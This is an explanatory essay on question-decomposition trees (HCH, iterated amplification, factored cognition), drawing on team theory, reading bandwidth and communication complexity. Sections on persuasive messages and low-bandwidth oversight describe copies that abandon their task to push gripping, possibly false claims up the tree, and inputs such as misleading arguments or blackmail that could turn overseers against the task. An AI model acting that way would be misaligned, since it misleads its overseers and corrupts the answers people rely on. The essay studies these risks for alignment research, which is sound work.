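# Communication bandwidth, lost context and tacit knowledge in question-decomposition trees

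## How a question-decomposition tree works

In a question-decomposition tree, one person receives a hard question, breaks it into smaller questions and hands each of them to someone else, who may break it up again. The answers are passed back up until the first person can answer the original question. In the versions discussed here, the same person fills every position. These versions assume that she can be copied at will, that each copy exists for only a few minutes or hours, and that copies communicate only through written messages. The copy that holds the original question is the root of the tree, and a sub-question together with everything asked beneath it is a branch. Nobody can copy people, so the tree is chiefly a thought experiment, though researchers have imitated it with groups of volunteers and with language models. Their interest comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make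 AI systems do what people intend.

The best-known version is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano first posted in January 2016, defines it using a man called Hugh and a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question from Hugh exactly as Hugh himself would if he could consult the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. The name contains itself because the definition is recursive. Rafael Harth, a commenter on the post, pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes that vary in the choice of person and the time each copy has to think, and that time spent waiting for the copies below must not count towards the asker's limit.

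### One call, from question to answer

The root copy might have fifteen minutes to answer the question "What would it cost this city to replace its lead water pipes within ten years?" It does not know the answer, so it writes three sub-questions: how many lead pipes the city has, what it costs to replace one, and what the disruption (closed streets, interrupted supply) will cost. Each goes to a new copy that has never seen the original question. In this invented example, the replies are 40,000 pipes, $9,000 a pipe and $60 million for disruption. The root copy multiplies, adds and writes "about $420 million", which is the only part of its work that remains after it ends.

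The copies below may have split their own questions too. The one counting pipes could ask how many houses went up before the city stopped using lead, and what share of them still have the original pipe. The one pricing a pipe could ask what comparable cities paid. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sketches a very similar breakdown for comparing two designs of a public transit system. It divides the cost of each design into construction, maintenance and non-financial costs, and includes disruption from building work in the non-financial costs.

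They also write a single call compactly as the transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A), which lists the question, then k sub-questions each followed by its answer, then the final answer. The order matters because the copy reads A₁ before it writes Q₂. If the first answer is that the city has only 200 lead pipes left, the root copy can drop the question about disruption and spend its remaining time on something else.

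Richard Kennaway commented on Christiano's post that the process might never end, because if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, every copy of him must do the same. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that this depends on Hugh's strategy. If Hugh forwards questions unchanged, the chain of copies goes on forever and nobody does any work. If he answers what he can and splits only the questions that are too complicated, the pieces shrink until some copy can answer directly, and a copy that gets stuck can report that it made no progress. Christiano accepted that the definition alone does not settle the matter. When chains of questions can go on forever, more than one pattern of answers satisfies the definition, and someone has to rule out the bad ones. A tree with a fixed number of levels avoids this problem.

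The scheme works best when each sub-question is self-contained, meaning that a copy can answer it correctly without knowing why anyone asked. Mathematics has clear examples, such as a toy problem in the paper by Christiano and colleagues that repeatedly applies a shuffling rule to up to 64 items. A copy can find where an item lands after 2k shuffles by asking where it lands after k, then asking where an item starting from that new position lands after another k. Neither question needs any background. "What does it cost to replace one lead pipe?" is not self-contained, because a contractor working to a ten-year deadline may charge more than one with no deadline, and the question doesn't mention the deadline.

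### Weak and strong HCH

*Epistemology of HCH* notes that alignment researchers now call the original definition weak HCH, because Christiano extended it in a later post. Weak HCH allows one question and one answer per call, after which the copy is gone. In the extended version, strong HCH, messages may contain pointers, which are short references that let a copy pass on a long text without restating it, or pass on another copy. An asker can also keep a copy it has consulted and ask it further questions.

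Christiano treats the difference as important. When a reader asked him what a large tree could achieve, he gave an estimate that held "at least if we strengthen the model by allowing pointers". But he often writes plain "HCH" for the strong version, while many of his readers take it to mean the weak one. Some descriptions of strong HCH also add a shared memory that every copy can read and write. Pointers affect how much a message can carry, and lasting copies affect whether the tree can remember anything, so an objection to one version may not apply to the other.

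### Training, and the reason for short lives

Christiano first offered HCH as the most precise statement he had of a person's "enlightened judgment" on a question. In practice, it serves as a target for training AI. Some tasks, such as making economic policy or designing a transit system, are too large for a person to perform or judge, so nobody can tell a system in training whether it did well. Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification to get around this. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current AI system, the system learns to imitate the team's answers, and the person then works with the improved system. At each step the team should be a little better than the system alone, so the system always has something better to imitate. If all goes well, it ends up approximating what an exponentially large team of copies of the person would say. HCH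 is the ideal form of that team, so whatever the tree loses is also missing from the target. The trained system need not copy the tree's steps, because the breakdown into sub-questions serves only to generate training data, and the system may learn to handle the problem as a whole.

Copies have short lives because training data for longer ones takes more work to collect. The data consists of examples of a person at work, and one example lasting ten years, at 2,000 hours a year, takes as many hours as 120,000 examples of ten minutes each. It also takes ten years to arrive. A life can't be too short, though, because a copy needs time to take in its question and still get something done. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the research non-profit Ought, gives a related reason for short lives. Its researchers know of only one concrete way to turn deliberation into training data, which is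 to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts, and that means breaking the thinking into many small tasks. When one person works alone for a month, most of the thinking leaves no record.

Some evidence suggests that a model can learn decomposition from relatively few examples. On five toy problems, Christiano and colleagues found that ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the decomposer. But the decomposer was a short program, not a person, and they say the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, described the idea as in its very early stages.

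### How large a tree gets

If every copy above the bottom level asks b sub-questions and there are d levels below the root, the number of copies is

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1).

If every copy above the bottom level asks three sub-questions and the tree has ten levels below the root, there are 88,573 copies in total. At fifteen minutes each, they do about 22,000 hours of work, or about eleven years of full-time work for one person. Two-thirds of the copies (59,049) are on the bottom level.

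How long the root waits depends on when each copy writes its questions. If every copy writes its three questions before reading any answer, the branches can run side by side. The longest chain is then eleven copies working fifteen minutes each, so the root waits under three hours. If every copy instead waits for one answer before writing its next question, it asks better questions, but only one copy in the whole tree is working at any moment, and the reply takes two and a half years of round-the-clock work.

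A large tree may also repeat work. Vaniver imagined a tree that tries to prove a mathematical conjecture by proving smaller results, and noted that it might prove the same result thousands of times, because messages normally pass only up and down the tree and one branch's results aren't visible to the others.

In the comments under Christiano's post, a reader, cousin_it, asked about a much larger tree. It would have ten levels, with one day and ten questions for each copy, and cousin_it wanted to know the hardest problem it could solve. That comes to 1.1 billion copies and about three million years of thought. Christiano guessed that the problem would be in the ballpark of getting from no calculus to general relativity, though he added that "it's hard to know and most people aren't so optimistic". The reader was not persuaded, arguing that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.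 Calculating the total time doesn't settle their disagreement, which is over whether three million years of thought split into single days can achieve anything like as much as three million uninterrupted years.

### Factored cognition

Ought named this question factored cognition and set out to test it. Its thought experiment starts with a person who has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question. The person could not answer a technical question from an unfamiliar field of physics, because learning the field takes too long. The person is then allowed to delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies, "just as capable and motivated", who also have fifteen minutes each. One such step gives 101 copies and about 25 hours of work. If each assistant can also have 100 assistants, there are 10,101 copies and some 2,500 hours of work. The question is which abilities become possible as the steps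 continue, and which never do.

Work is "factored" only if its pieces are small enough for individuals "who don't know the big picture", as Ought (2018) put it in its July progress update. By then Ought had tried the method only informally, with one person working through a whole tree alone. This is much easier because someone who has just written the root question still has it in mind when answering the sub-questions. Ought recognised the problem and planned trials with about five participants to find out how much harder decomposition becomes when people really are isolated from the wider context. It later ran a relay in which programmers worked on shared puzzles.

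### Two ways for an organisation to fail

A city that put the lead-pipe question to its own staff could get a bad answer for two reasons. One is conflicting interests. The works department might pad its estimate to protect next year's budget, or a contractor might quote too low a price to win the job. The other is the difficulty of coordinating. Even if everyone is honest and diligent, they may spend much of their time explaining things to one another, and an engineer may price the job for summer because nobody mentioned that half of it will happen in winter.

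A tree of copies seems to remove conflicting interests. Christiano and colleagues write that the copies exist only to solve the problem they are given, so there is no need to manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences". This is hard to guarantee, however. *Epistemology of HCH* applies to HCH an argument that Joe Collman first made about AI debate: a copy that wants what is best for the world might ignore a dull question and send back something more valuable, such as the cure for a disease. If we make the stronger assumption that every copy wants the root question answered well and makes an honest attempt at its sub-question, then only coordination can fail.

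It can do so in four ways. A handoff can lose context, meaning relevant information that the asker knows but did not write down. The copy pricing a pipe, for example, was never told about the ten-year deadline. Some knowledge is tacit, so a copy may develop a feel for the city's patchy records in its fifteen minutes but not convey it in its answer. Separate branches can fill the same gap differently, as when one copy counts pipes only as far as the property line and another prices them all the way to the kitchen tap. And because each copy ends when it has answered, the tree has no memory or routines, so the ten-thousandth copy to estimate a price starts with no more experience than the first.

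## Does coordination still cost anything when everyone wants the same thing?

In 2022, John Wentworth and Wei Dai, who both write on AI alignment, argued about how much trouble would remain in a tree of honest copies with one shared goal. The exchange took place under Wentworth's post "Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment". (Problem factorization means splitting a problem into parts for other people to solve.) Wentworth called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and saw no reason to expect it to work better than real bureaucracies. He wrote that most people in real bureaucracies are decent and honestly trying to help, so bad intentions cannot be the main reason bureaucracies perform badly. He also warned that the post gave his gut reactions, which were harsher than his considered view.

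### Wei Dai's objection and Wentworth's reply

Wei Dai answered that human organisations may be poor evidence about a tree. People in an organisation have different interests and values, even when most of them consciously try to help. They are also expensive, so an organisation has to limit how many it employs, while a tree can have any number of coordinators.

Wei Dai supported the point about interests with economics. Economists who explain why firms exist, or where markets waste resources, assume in their models that participants want different things. Without that assumption, he argued, most of the inefficiency in the models disappears, and it even becomes puzzling that large hierarchical firms exist, since everyone could work as an independent contractor and sell services on the open market. He held this view with some doubt and was sceptical of HCH for other reasons too, but he objected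 that Wentworth had not explained why the problems of human institutions should carry over to HCH.

Wentworth drew a different lesson from some of the same literature. He thought a major limit on organisations was credit assignment, which means working out whose work contributed what to a result. If sales rise after a company changes both its product and its price, the company needs to know which change helped before it can decide what to do next. This is true however loyal its staff are, although economists usually treat credit assignment as a matter of rewarding people correctly. Wentworth made the same argument about prices, which help people decide where a scarce resource will do most good even if they all share one goal.

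Wei Dai replied that everyone in a real firm has a reason to claim too much credit, so experience of real firms cannot show that credit assignment would still be hard if nobody overclaimed. Wentworth said that hardly anyone gamed the system at the start-ups of about 20 people where he had worked, yet they still had plenty of coordination problems. This is one person's recollection, and the people in those start-ups differed in training and temperament, unlike copies of one person. It is some evidence that good intentions aren't enough, but it doesn't show how much trouble identical copies would have.

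Another commenter said that early in the Covid pandemic, his household spent hours every week negotiating which activities to allow. The housemates then replaced the rules with a tax. Anyone could do anything if they estimated the infection risk in "microcovids" (one is a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease) and paid the house $1 for each. He said the tax saved a great deal of negotiation even though everyone trusted each other to report honestly. His team at work also used prices. When someone asked a colleague to stay late for a meeting, the colleague might name a price far higher than the asker expected, because staying was inconvenient for a reason the asker didn't know about.

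These examples support Wentworth's claim that prices carry information between people who trust each other. They are less clear about people with identical goals, since one housemate may have wanted a dinner out more than the others wanted her to have it. Wei Dai accepted the point about information and added that conflicting interests make pricing worse, because people then misstate their costs and some worthwhile trades never happen. He also said that if working out the costs is only laborious, a tree with unlimited free labour can do it.

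### One shared payoff, divided information

Economists have a theory of organisations without conflicting interests. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, presented the study of a particularly simple form of organisation as a first step in a larger task. Marschak and Radner later studied, in *Economic Theory of Teams*, how best to gather information and distribute it among decision-makers with common interests and beliefs. Every member of such a team receives the same payoff but sees different facts. A tree of honest copies fits this definition unusually well, because the copies start with the same beliefs as well as the same goal.

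Ann and Bob are a team, and each sees a different fair coin toss. Ann must say whether the coins match, and the team earns $1 if she is right. Whatever her coin shows, Bob's is equally likely to show heads or tails, so any answer she gives is right half the time and the team earns 50 cents on average. If Bob can send her one bit ("heads" or "tails"), she is always right and the team earns $1. His message is therefore worth 50 cents. If it cost 60 cents to send, the best possible team would send nothing and be wrong half the time.

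Ann and Bob want the same thing, yet the team loses money whenever the message is missing or costs money to send. Extra labour doesn't help if it goes to the wrong place. A thousand copies of Ann who know only what she knows would still be right only half the time, because none of them has seen Bob's coin.

Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about whole economies in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". The facts a central planner would need, such as which machine is idle or which supplier is running late, are scattered among millions of people. In his best-known example, tin becomes scarcer. People who use tin don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal, because a higher price is enough to make them use less. A planner with perfectly obedient and honest subordinates would still have to collect the facts, so this part of the argument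 does not depend on conflicting interests. Hayek also wanted prices to give people a reason to act on what they know, and that part matters much less in a tree.

Wentworth remarked during the exchange that economists explain the need for prices by pointing to conflicting goals, even though prices seem useful without them. Another commenter replied that economists of Hayek's school had long described prices as a way to spread a calculation over many people. Wentworth agreed that they discussed the idea but said he rarely saw it in their mathematics. Groves and Radner had worked out a mathematical model of this kind fifty years earlier, in *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (1972). They explicitly left out incentives and compared their managers to computers that an engineer programs to maximise the output of the whole system.

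In their model, one manager controls a scarce resource and each of the others runs an enterprise that needs some of it. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a depot has 10 tonnes of steel for two workshops. With K tonnes, the first workshop produces 16K − K² units and the second produces 8K − K². Each workshop's manager knows that workshop's formula, while the depot's manager knows only that both formulas have this general shape. If the depot's manager splits the steel equally, the workshops produce 55 and 15 units, or 70 in total.

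Now the depot announces a price of 4 units per tonne and asks each workshop how much it would buy. The first asks for 6 tonnes, because beyond that an extra tonne yields less than it costs, and the second asks for 2. The depot then gives each workshop one of the 2 remaining tonnes. With 7 and 3 tonnes, they produce 63 and 15 units. The total of 78 is the most that 10 tonnes can yield, and the depot found this split using one price and two short replies.

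The full model gives each enterprise manager another private decision, such as which production technique to use. Groves and Radner found that the team does as well when each manager sends the depot only a demand as when each sends everything about the enterprise. The team would do slightly better if every manager knew everything. But as the number of enterprises grows, this gap stays below a fixed limit while the total benefit of communicating keeps growing, so the gap shrinks towards zero as a share of that benefit.

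Their result counts against the idea that inefficiency requires conflicting interests, since the workshops share a goal and still do worse without messages. It also gives Wei Dai some support, because very short messages recover nearly all of the lost performance. But the workshops are an easy case because the depot already knows what a demand means and how to use it, whereas a copy asking about lead pipes may not know which facts matter.

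People also find it hard to decide who should tell whom what. *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory* reports a test in which sixty business and government executives recommended an information system for an imaginary sugar plantation. Ten percent chose the system that was best under team theory. The rest made inefficient recommendations that sometimes contradicted one another, and few of the sixty did any mathematics. Copies would still have to find a good system, though they could try to work it out once and then all use it.

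Computer designers meet the same difficulty with machines that have no interests. Malone and Crowston (1991), in *Toward an Interdisciplinary Theory of Coordination*, observed that connecting many processors is easy compared with getting them to work on different aspects of one problem. They proposed general models of coordination that treat incentives, mental capacity and communication costs as separate quantities, which can take different values for people, computers or animals. In those terms, a tree of honest copies removes the incentive problem, but limited mental capacity and communication costs remain.

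In real organisations, it is harder to tell whether a problem comes from conflicting goals or poor information. Groves noted that employees far down a hierarchy may pursue goals quite different from the organisation's, particularly when its leaders lack the information to monitor them. An observer who sees a department waste money may blame selfishness when better information would have prevented the waste. It is therefore difficult to learn from ordinary firms how much trouble would remain if everyone shared a goal.

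### Specialists who don't always hear each other

The workshops needed nothing from each other except a fair division of steel. Many jobs have parts that must also fit together, a case Dessein and Santos (2003) modelled in *Adaptive Organizations*. Their workers gain from specialising, but each has to adapt to local facts that only he can see, and the others have to adjust to what he does. He can tell them his plans, but each message gets through only with probability p, and he never learns whether it did. Dessein and Santos state that incentives play no role in the model.

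Suppose one crew is digging a trench while another prepares the pipe fittings. The planned depth is 100 cm, but the diggers find that the ground requires 130 cm. The harm from digging to the wrong depth is the square of the error in centimetres, and so is the harm from making fittings that don't match the depth dug. If the diggers can always tell the fitters the new depth, they should dig to 130 cm. If their message gets through only half the time, and the fitters otherwise prepare for 100 cm, the best depth is 120 cm. The expected harm is then 10² + ½ × 20² = 300, compared with 450 if the diggers go to 130 cm and 900 if they keep to the plan.

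More generally, the diggers should make this fraction of the adjustment that the ground calls for:

φ / (φ + β(1 − p)),

where φ is the importance of fitting local conditions and β is the importance of matching the other crew. (The formula leaves out the cost of training and equipping workers to depart from the plan, which the full model includes.) With φ and β equal and p at one half, the fraction is two-thirds. Both crews do the best they can for the shared project, and they still end up with a trench that is too shallow and fittings that may not match it.

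If the ground never varied, the loss would disappear, because everyone could follow the plan. Dessein and Santos therefore argue that the need for coordination depends on how far an organisation tries to adapt. An organisation can give one worker several connected tasks, stick more closely to the plan, or spend more on communication. They mention workers' interests only in passing, when they note that strict instructions may also make it easier to monitor lazy workers. The loss in the trench example occurs even though none of the workers are lazy.

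These remedies are only partly available in a tree. One copy can do both jobs only if they fit into the short time it has. Sticking to a plan works when the copy at the root can predict what the copies below will find. Better communication is difficult because copies in different branches normally can't see each other's results.

### What unlimited copies can and cannot absorb

Wei Dai's other premise was that a tree can add coordinators cheaply. Wentworth doubted that this would help much. He said that coordinators aren't most organisations' largest expense, which suggests that the benefit of adding more falls off quickly. As a counterargument, he said that managers may hire too few coordinators because the new ones would compete with them for influence. He also gave some weight to the very high cost of good coordinators.

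Free copies do eliminate some costs. If a tree has 1,000 findings, checking whether any two contradict each other means comparing 499,500 pairs. A company would never pay for this, but a tree can assign one copy to each pair, provided someone can send each copy the right two findings. It can also put many teams on the same question and have others criticise their work. In a separate discussion with Wentworth, a defender of HCH suggested that more than 99% of HCH's effort could go into this kind of checking.

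Adding copies doesn't increase how much any one copy can read. Suppose the root has time for ten short reports and the tree has 1,000 findings. A hundred copies can summarise ten findings each, another ten can summarise those summaries, and the root can read the final ten. A million findings would need five layers of summaries. When the findings are costs to be added up, each layer can pass on a total without losing anything. The depot could even serve a million workshops this way, because coordinators could add up the demands on the way to the root and pass back only each workshop's share of the spare steel. But sometimes a detail in one finding matters only because of a detail in another. A copy that has seen just one of them may leave it out, and adding more summarisers doesn't guarantee that any copy sees both.

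Another commenter under the post described this from his experience of designing complex devices in teams of about ten. The members had to explain things to each other constantly, because the best solution to a laser problem might be a different algorithm or a closer look at what the user really needed. He expected the project to collapse if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten, because far fewer people would know enough about both the laser and the algorithm to connect them.

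Wentworth raised a related difficulty: if the root can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake, it probably can't tell who is good at spotting the difference either, so delegating the judgement leaves it with the same problem. The defender of HCH replied that the root could send the whole question to many competing teams and let copies ask for clarification at every step. That would help with errors that someone in the tree can recognise, but Wentworth was worried about errors that nobody recognises. He saw no way for the people in the tree to discover from its output that they had asked the wrong questions.

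Adding labour also doesn't shorten a chain of questions in which each depends on the previous answer. The ideal tree can wait without penalty, but one commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that in training, each further level of depth takes more rounds, while adding width takes fewer resources.

### Shah's differences between trees and bureaucracies

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, was more hopeful than Wentworth and listed four differences between such a tree and a real bureaucracy. The first was that typical bureaucrats don't seem to share their organisation's goals. Wentworth asked why simulated people would be any better. Shah replied that he was imagining an AI system that just tries to do its task, without a person's other wants. He added that even copies with human wants would have less politics because they are identical. He acknowledged that producing an AI system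 that just tries to do its task might be the hard part.

Shah's second difference was that copies need to work out only once how to coordinate, whereas a human organisation has to teach every employee. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that if so much depended on it, proposals should make it more central and someone should test it on people.

They disagreed more sharply about size. Shah noted that after 100 rounds of training in which each copy can ask two questions, the system approximates a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ members, or about 10³⁰. He thought a bureaucracy that large might be able to use strategies that no human organisation could. Wentworth answered that real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone could defend any failing scheme by saying it might work at an enormous size. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if teams of copies with fifteen minutes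 each do at least slightly better than one such copy, and larger teams do better than smaller ones. The workshop model shows that growth need not make coordination worse, but only for a problem in which messages add up neatly.

Finally, Shah pointed out that outsiders impose rules on large organisations that small teams can ignore, and he expected a tree to escape these rules. Another commenter suggested that safety requirements, such as making every step of the reasoning transparent, might burden a tree in the same way. Shah was unsure, but he expected designers to think more carefully about their feedback to an AI system than outsiders do about the rules they impose on bureaucracies.

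Shah and Wentworth both thought that small teams can beat individuals. Shah imagined that a group of his copies would do far better than he would alone, once they had time to practise a way of working together. Wentworth also thought a small team of his copies would do much better, but he expected them to avoid using very many copies.

Another commenter said that companies plainly do things no individual could. Wentworth replied that a tree must also succeed without anyone doing a large part of the work. Assembly lines prove that some problems split well. But he argued that a tree meant to solve AI alignment would need to split every sub-problem it met, and that a single one people can't split without missing something crucial could ruin the result.

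### Persuasive messages among honest copies

Wentworth also described how a tree could go wrong without anyone having bad intentions. A copy far down the tree ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, followed by a gripping argument. The reader above passes it on, and so does the next. A huge tree would produce many such messages, and those that people find hardest not to repeat would be the most likely to reach the root, whether or not they are true. He compared this to "unconscious economics", the idea that selection can shape what a group does regardless of what its members intend.

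His example breaks the assumption that every copy makes an honest attempt at its own question, but the same process can occur when every copy is honest. Ten copies could honestly estimate the price of replacing a pipe, and the copy above them might still choose the most confident estimate over a more careful one. Wentworth added that people tend to reflexively play down evidence against their own answers, which makes those answers more convincing and more likely to be passed up the tree.

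The risk depends heavily on how often readers pass a bad message on. The earlier tree, with three sub-questions per copy and ten levels below the root, has 59,049 bottom-level copies. If one in a thousand of them sends up a gripping but false claim, there are about 59 such claims, and nine readers must pass on each one for it to reach the root. If each reader does so nine times in ten, an average of about 23 claims reach the root. If each does so half the time, the average falls to about 0.1.

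Adding a level triples the number of claims but also adds one more reader who might stop each one. The expected number that get through therefore grows with depth whenever readers pass on more than a third of the claims they see. This assumes readers decide independently, which makes the tree look safer than it probably is. An argument that fools one copy of a person will probably fool the next copy too, so nine identical readers may give little more protection than one.

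A commenter suggested that HCH was so vulnerable because it lacked frequent contact with experiments, and asked whether it would do better if the people in it worked in a laboratory. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if copies could run experiments. He also thought copies of himself would look out for persuasive nonsense, though he wasn't confident, and he was much more pessimistic about most other people. The commenter proposed filling each position in the tree with a small team of different people, which would make it less likely that every reader shared the same blind spot.

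Shah agreed that this kind of selection could become a major problem, but he did not think there was strong real-world evidence that it alone made teams not worth having.

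## How much information a question and an answer can carry

Every copy in a tree reads at human speed, however large the tree grows. A copy's bandwidth is the amount of information it can take in or send out during its life. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. At about 240 words a minute, a copy with fifteen minutes can read at most 3,600 words if it does nothing else, or 2,400 if it keeps five minutes for thinking and writing.

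In the earlier tree with three sub-questions per copy and ten levels below the root, each of the root's three branches contains 29,524 copies, which together do about 7,400 hours of work. If the root spends all its time reading three equally long answers, it can read 1,200 words from each branch. An eleventh level would triple the work behind each answer, but the root could still read only 1,200 words from each branch.

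Writing may restrict the tree even more. A copy that types 40 words a minute for five minutes produces 200 words, which have to cover three sub-questions and an answer. If each is 50 words long, the root would receive only three 50-word answers, or 150 words, from everything beneath it.

### From words to bits

Word counts measure information only roughly, because a reader can predict some words and not others. A more exact unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon (1951) estimated how many bits English carries by asking people to guess an unfamiliar text one character at a time, counting the space as a 27th letter. In one passage of 129 characters, the guesser got 89 right on the first try. With the previous 100 characters visible, the first guess was right in 80 of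 100 cases. Shannon calculated that, with that much context, each new character carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits.

He put the average English word at 4.5 letters, or 5.5 characters with the space, so 3,600 words come to 19,800 characters. The number of bits in them depends heavily on what the reader can already predict:

| What the reader can predict | Bits per word | Bits in 3,600 words |
|---|---|---|
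| Nothing: all 27 characters are equally likely | 26 | 94,000 |
| How common each word is, ignoring context | 11.8 | 43,000 |
| The next character from the last 100 (Shannon's upper bound) | 7.2 | 26,000 |
| The next character from the last 100 (Shannon's lower bound) | 3.3 | 12,000 |

The highest estimate is about eight times the lowest, but even the highest is less than 12 kilobytes.

Language models now do the guessing in place of people. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) used one on 925 short stories and found a rate consistent with about one bit per character. The rate was lower for children's stories and higher for poetry. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that estimates for web pages agree with Shannon's bounds when the model has 100 characters of preceding text. The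 estimates keep falling slowly as that text grows to about 10,000 characters, because distant passages still help to predict the next character. A copy that reads for fifteen minutes covers about twice that many characters, so it probably gets less information from the later pages of a long report than from the opening ones.

Shannon also described a way to shorten messages that suits copies well. A writer could leave out every letter that the guesser got right, and the guesser's identical twin could restore them by making the same guesses. He said the twin must be "mathematically, not just biologically identical", which copies of one person nearly are. For the passage of 129 characters, the writer would send only 40 letters and mark the gaps. But guessing the missing letters takes longer than reading them, so the method saves bits but not the reader's time. It also works only if the twin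 has seen the same text up to that point, and a copy lower in the tree has not seen what the asker saw. Counting bits also can't show whether the asker remembered to mention the ten-year deadline.

### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers

In iterated amplification, the overseer is the person who answers questions with the help of AI copies. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, noticed that Christiano's writing supports two interpretations of this role. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, reads as much of the input as she can in that time, and accepts any request in ordinary language. A low-bandwidth overseer looks only at inputs from a fixed, finite set. This restriction applies to both the question she receives and the answers to her sub-questions, but she can pass longer material to other copies without looking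 at it.

As Saunders reports, Christiano speculated that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. Picking one item out of 10⁸ takes about 27 bits, and one out of 10³⁰ takes about 100. Saunders converted this range to 6 to 24 pixels of a picture with 16 shades of grey, or 2 to 7 words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000. He also gave 10 to 38 words of typical English, but he seems to have divided by 2.62 bits, Shannon's figure for a letter. Dividing by Shannon's figure for a word, 11.82 bits, gives 2 to 8 words. The root question about lead pipes has fifteen words, or about 177 bits at that rate, so a low-bandwidth copy could not read it whole even with the 100 bits that Christiano thought probably unsafe.

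With so few possible inputs, someone could show the person every input, record her responses in a table, and from then on look up the response instead of asking her. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that a tree of low-bandwidth overseers could.

The table stays small only if the limit covers everything a copy sees in its life. A question and three answers, each drawn from 10⁸ possibilities, make 10³² combinations. In principle, the same argument applies to a copy that reads for fifteen minutes, since it can see only finitely many texts. But even if it read only 12,000 bits, its table would need 2¹²⁰⁰⁰ entries, so nobody could write it out or check it.

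### Why anyone would want narrow messages

Christiano accepted such a severe limit for security reasons. Some input, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might turn a well-meaning overseer against the task. It might arrive with the original question, or some copy might stumble on it, and it could then spread through the tree like the gripping messages that Wentworth described.

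If the set of inputs is small, people can search it for such texts before they build the tree. A tester who spends 30 seconds on each input can check about 240,000 in a working year of 2,000 hours. Ten testers would need about 40 years to check 10⁸ inputs, and 400 would need about one. No team of testers could check 10³⁰. A 30-second check may also miss an argument that takes effect after ten minutes of thought, so even a completed search would not prove the set safe.

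This security requires people to work out in advance how to think in very small pieces. A high-bandwidth overseer can read a summary of a decision and use her judgement, but a low-bandwidth overseer needs explicit methods for reaching the same judgement, and a poor method can do harm even if every copy follows it honestly. Saunders gave the example of splitting the question "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" This seemingly harmless split leads to an action chosen to score as highly as possible on an approximate description of the user's values, and that action may exploit errors in the description.

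Some abilities also disappear when no copy sees the whole task. Translation is the usual example. Christiano accepted this loss, provided the tree can learn to safely use outside help, such as human translators. He also thought narrow copies could do more than people expect. His evidence was three rounds of a game in which two debaters argued about what a picture showed. One debater might say it showed a cat because of the pointed ears, then defend the ears by pointing to two lines that meet at an angle, and so on until the dispute came down to a single pixel, which the judge could look at. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree could follow the same steps in reverse to recognise the picture.

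Three informal rounds are weak evidence, and the debaters, unlike narrow copies, had the advantage of seeing the whole picture. They already knew which ears and lines to mention because they could see them, but a tree working up from pixels would have to search for them.

Saunders became more nervous about Christiano's approach once he understood that it relied on low-bandwidth oversight. He warned readers who find the high-bandwidth version plausible not to count Christiano's confidence in the low-bandwidth version as support for it. Ought's trials, in which people could read and write ordinary text, mainly test high-bandwidth trees. If those trees fail, low-bandwidth ones will fail too. Even if they succeed, low-bandwidth trees would still require cutting each task into much smaller pieces.

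Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, later told Wei Dai that a low-bandwidth overseer seemed unlikely to be competitive, meaning it would not keep up with AI systems trained without such limits. He would have liked it to work, but preferred to filter dangerous inputs. He was giving his impression and had not calculated the difference. Competitiveness matters because a developer who limits message size for safety gains little if everyone else uses a more capable system without the limit.

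### Questions that compress and questions that don't

How long a message needs to be depends on the question. In 1979, the computer scientist Andrew Yao began the formal study of this dependence, now known as communication complexity. In his basic set-up, two parties each hold half of the input and want to compute something that depends on both halves. Each can do unlimited computation, and the theory measures only how many bits they exchange.

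Adding up costs is easy in this sense. Suppose two copies each know the replacement costs of a different 500 streets, in whole dollars, with no street above $1 million. Sending one full list would take about 10,000 bits. But one copy can add up its list and send the total, which takes only 29 bits, and the other can add its own total to get the answer.

Checking whether two lists share an item can take far more communication. Suppose one copy has a list of addresses with lead pipes, the other has a list of addresses where young children live, and they must determine whether any address is on both. The city has 100,000 addresses, and either list could contain any of them. In the worst case, the copies have to exchange at least 100,000 bits, about as much as sending one full list as a yes or no for every address.

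The proof uses pairs of lists where the second list contains exactly the addresses missing from the first. These lists never overlap, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ such pairs, because each address can go on either list. Suppose two different pairs led to exactly the same exchange of messages. If the second lists were swapped between the pairs, both copies would receive the same messages as before and again answer that nothing overlaps. That answer would be wrong, because at least one of the swapped pairs does overlap. With two addresses, for instance, the pairs might be Elm Street with Oak Street, and Oak Street with Elm Street. After the swap, each street is paired with itself. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ pairs therefore needs its own exchange of messages, which takes at least 100,000 bits.

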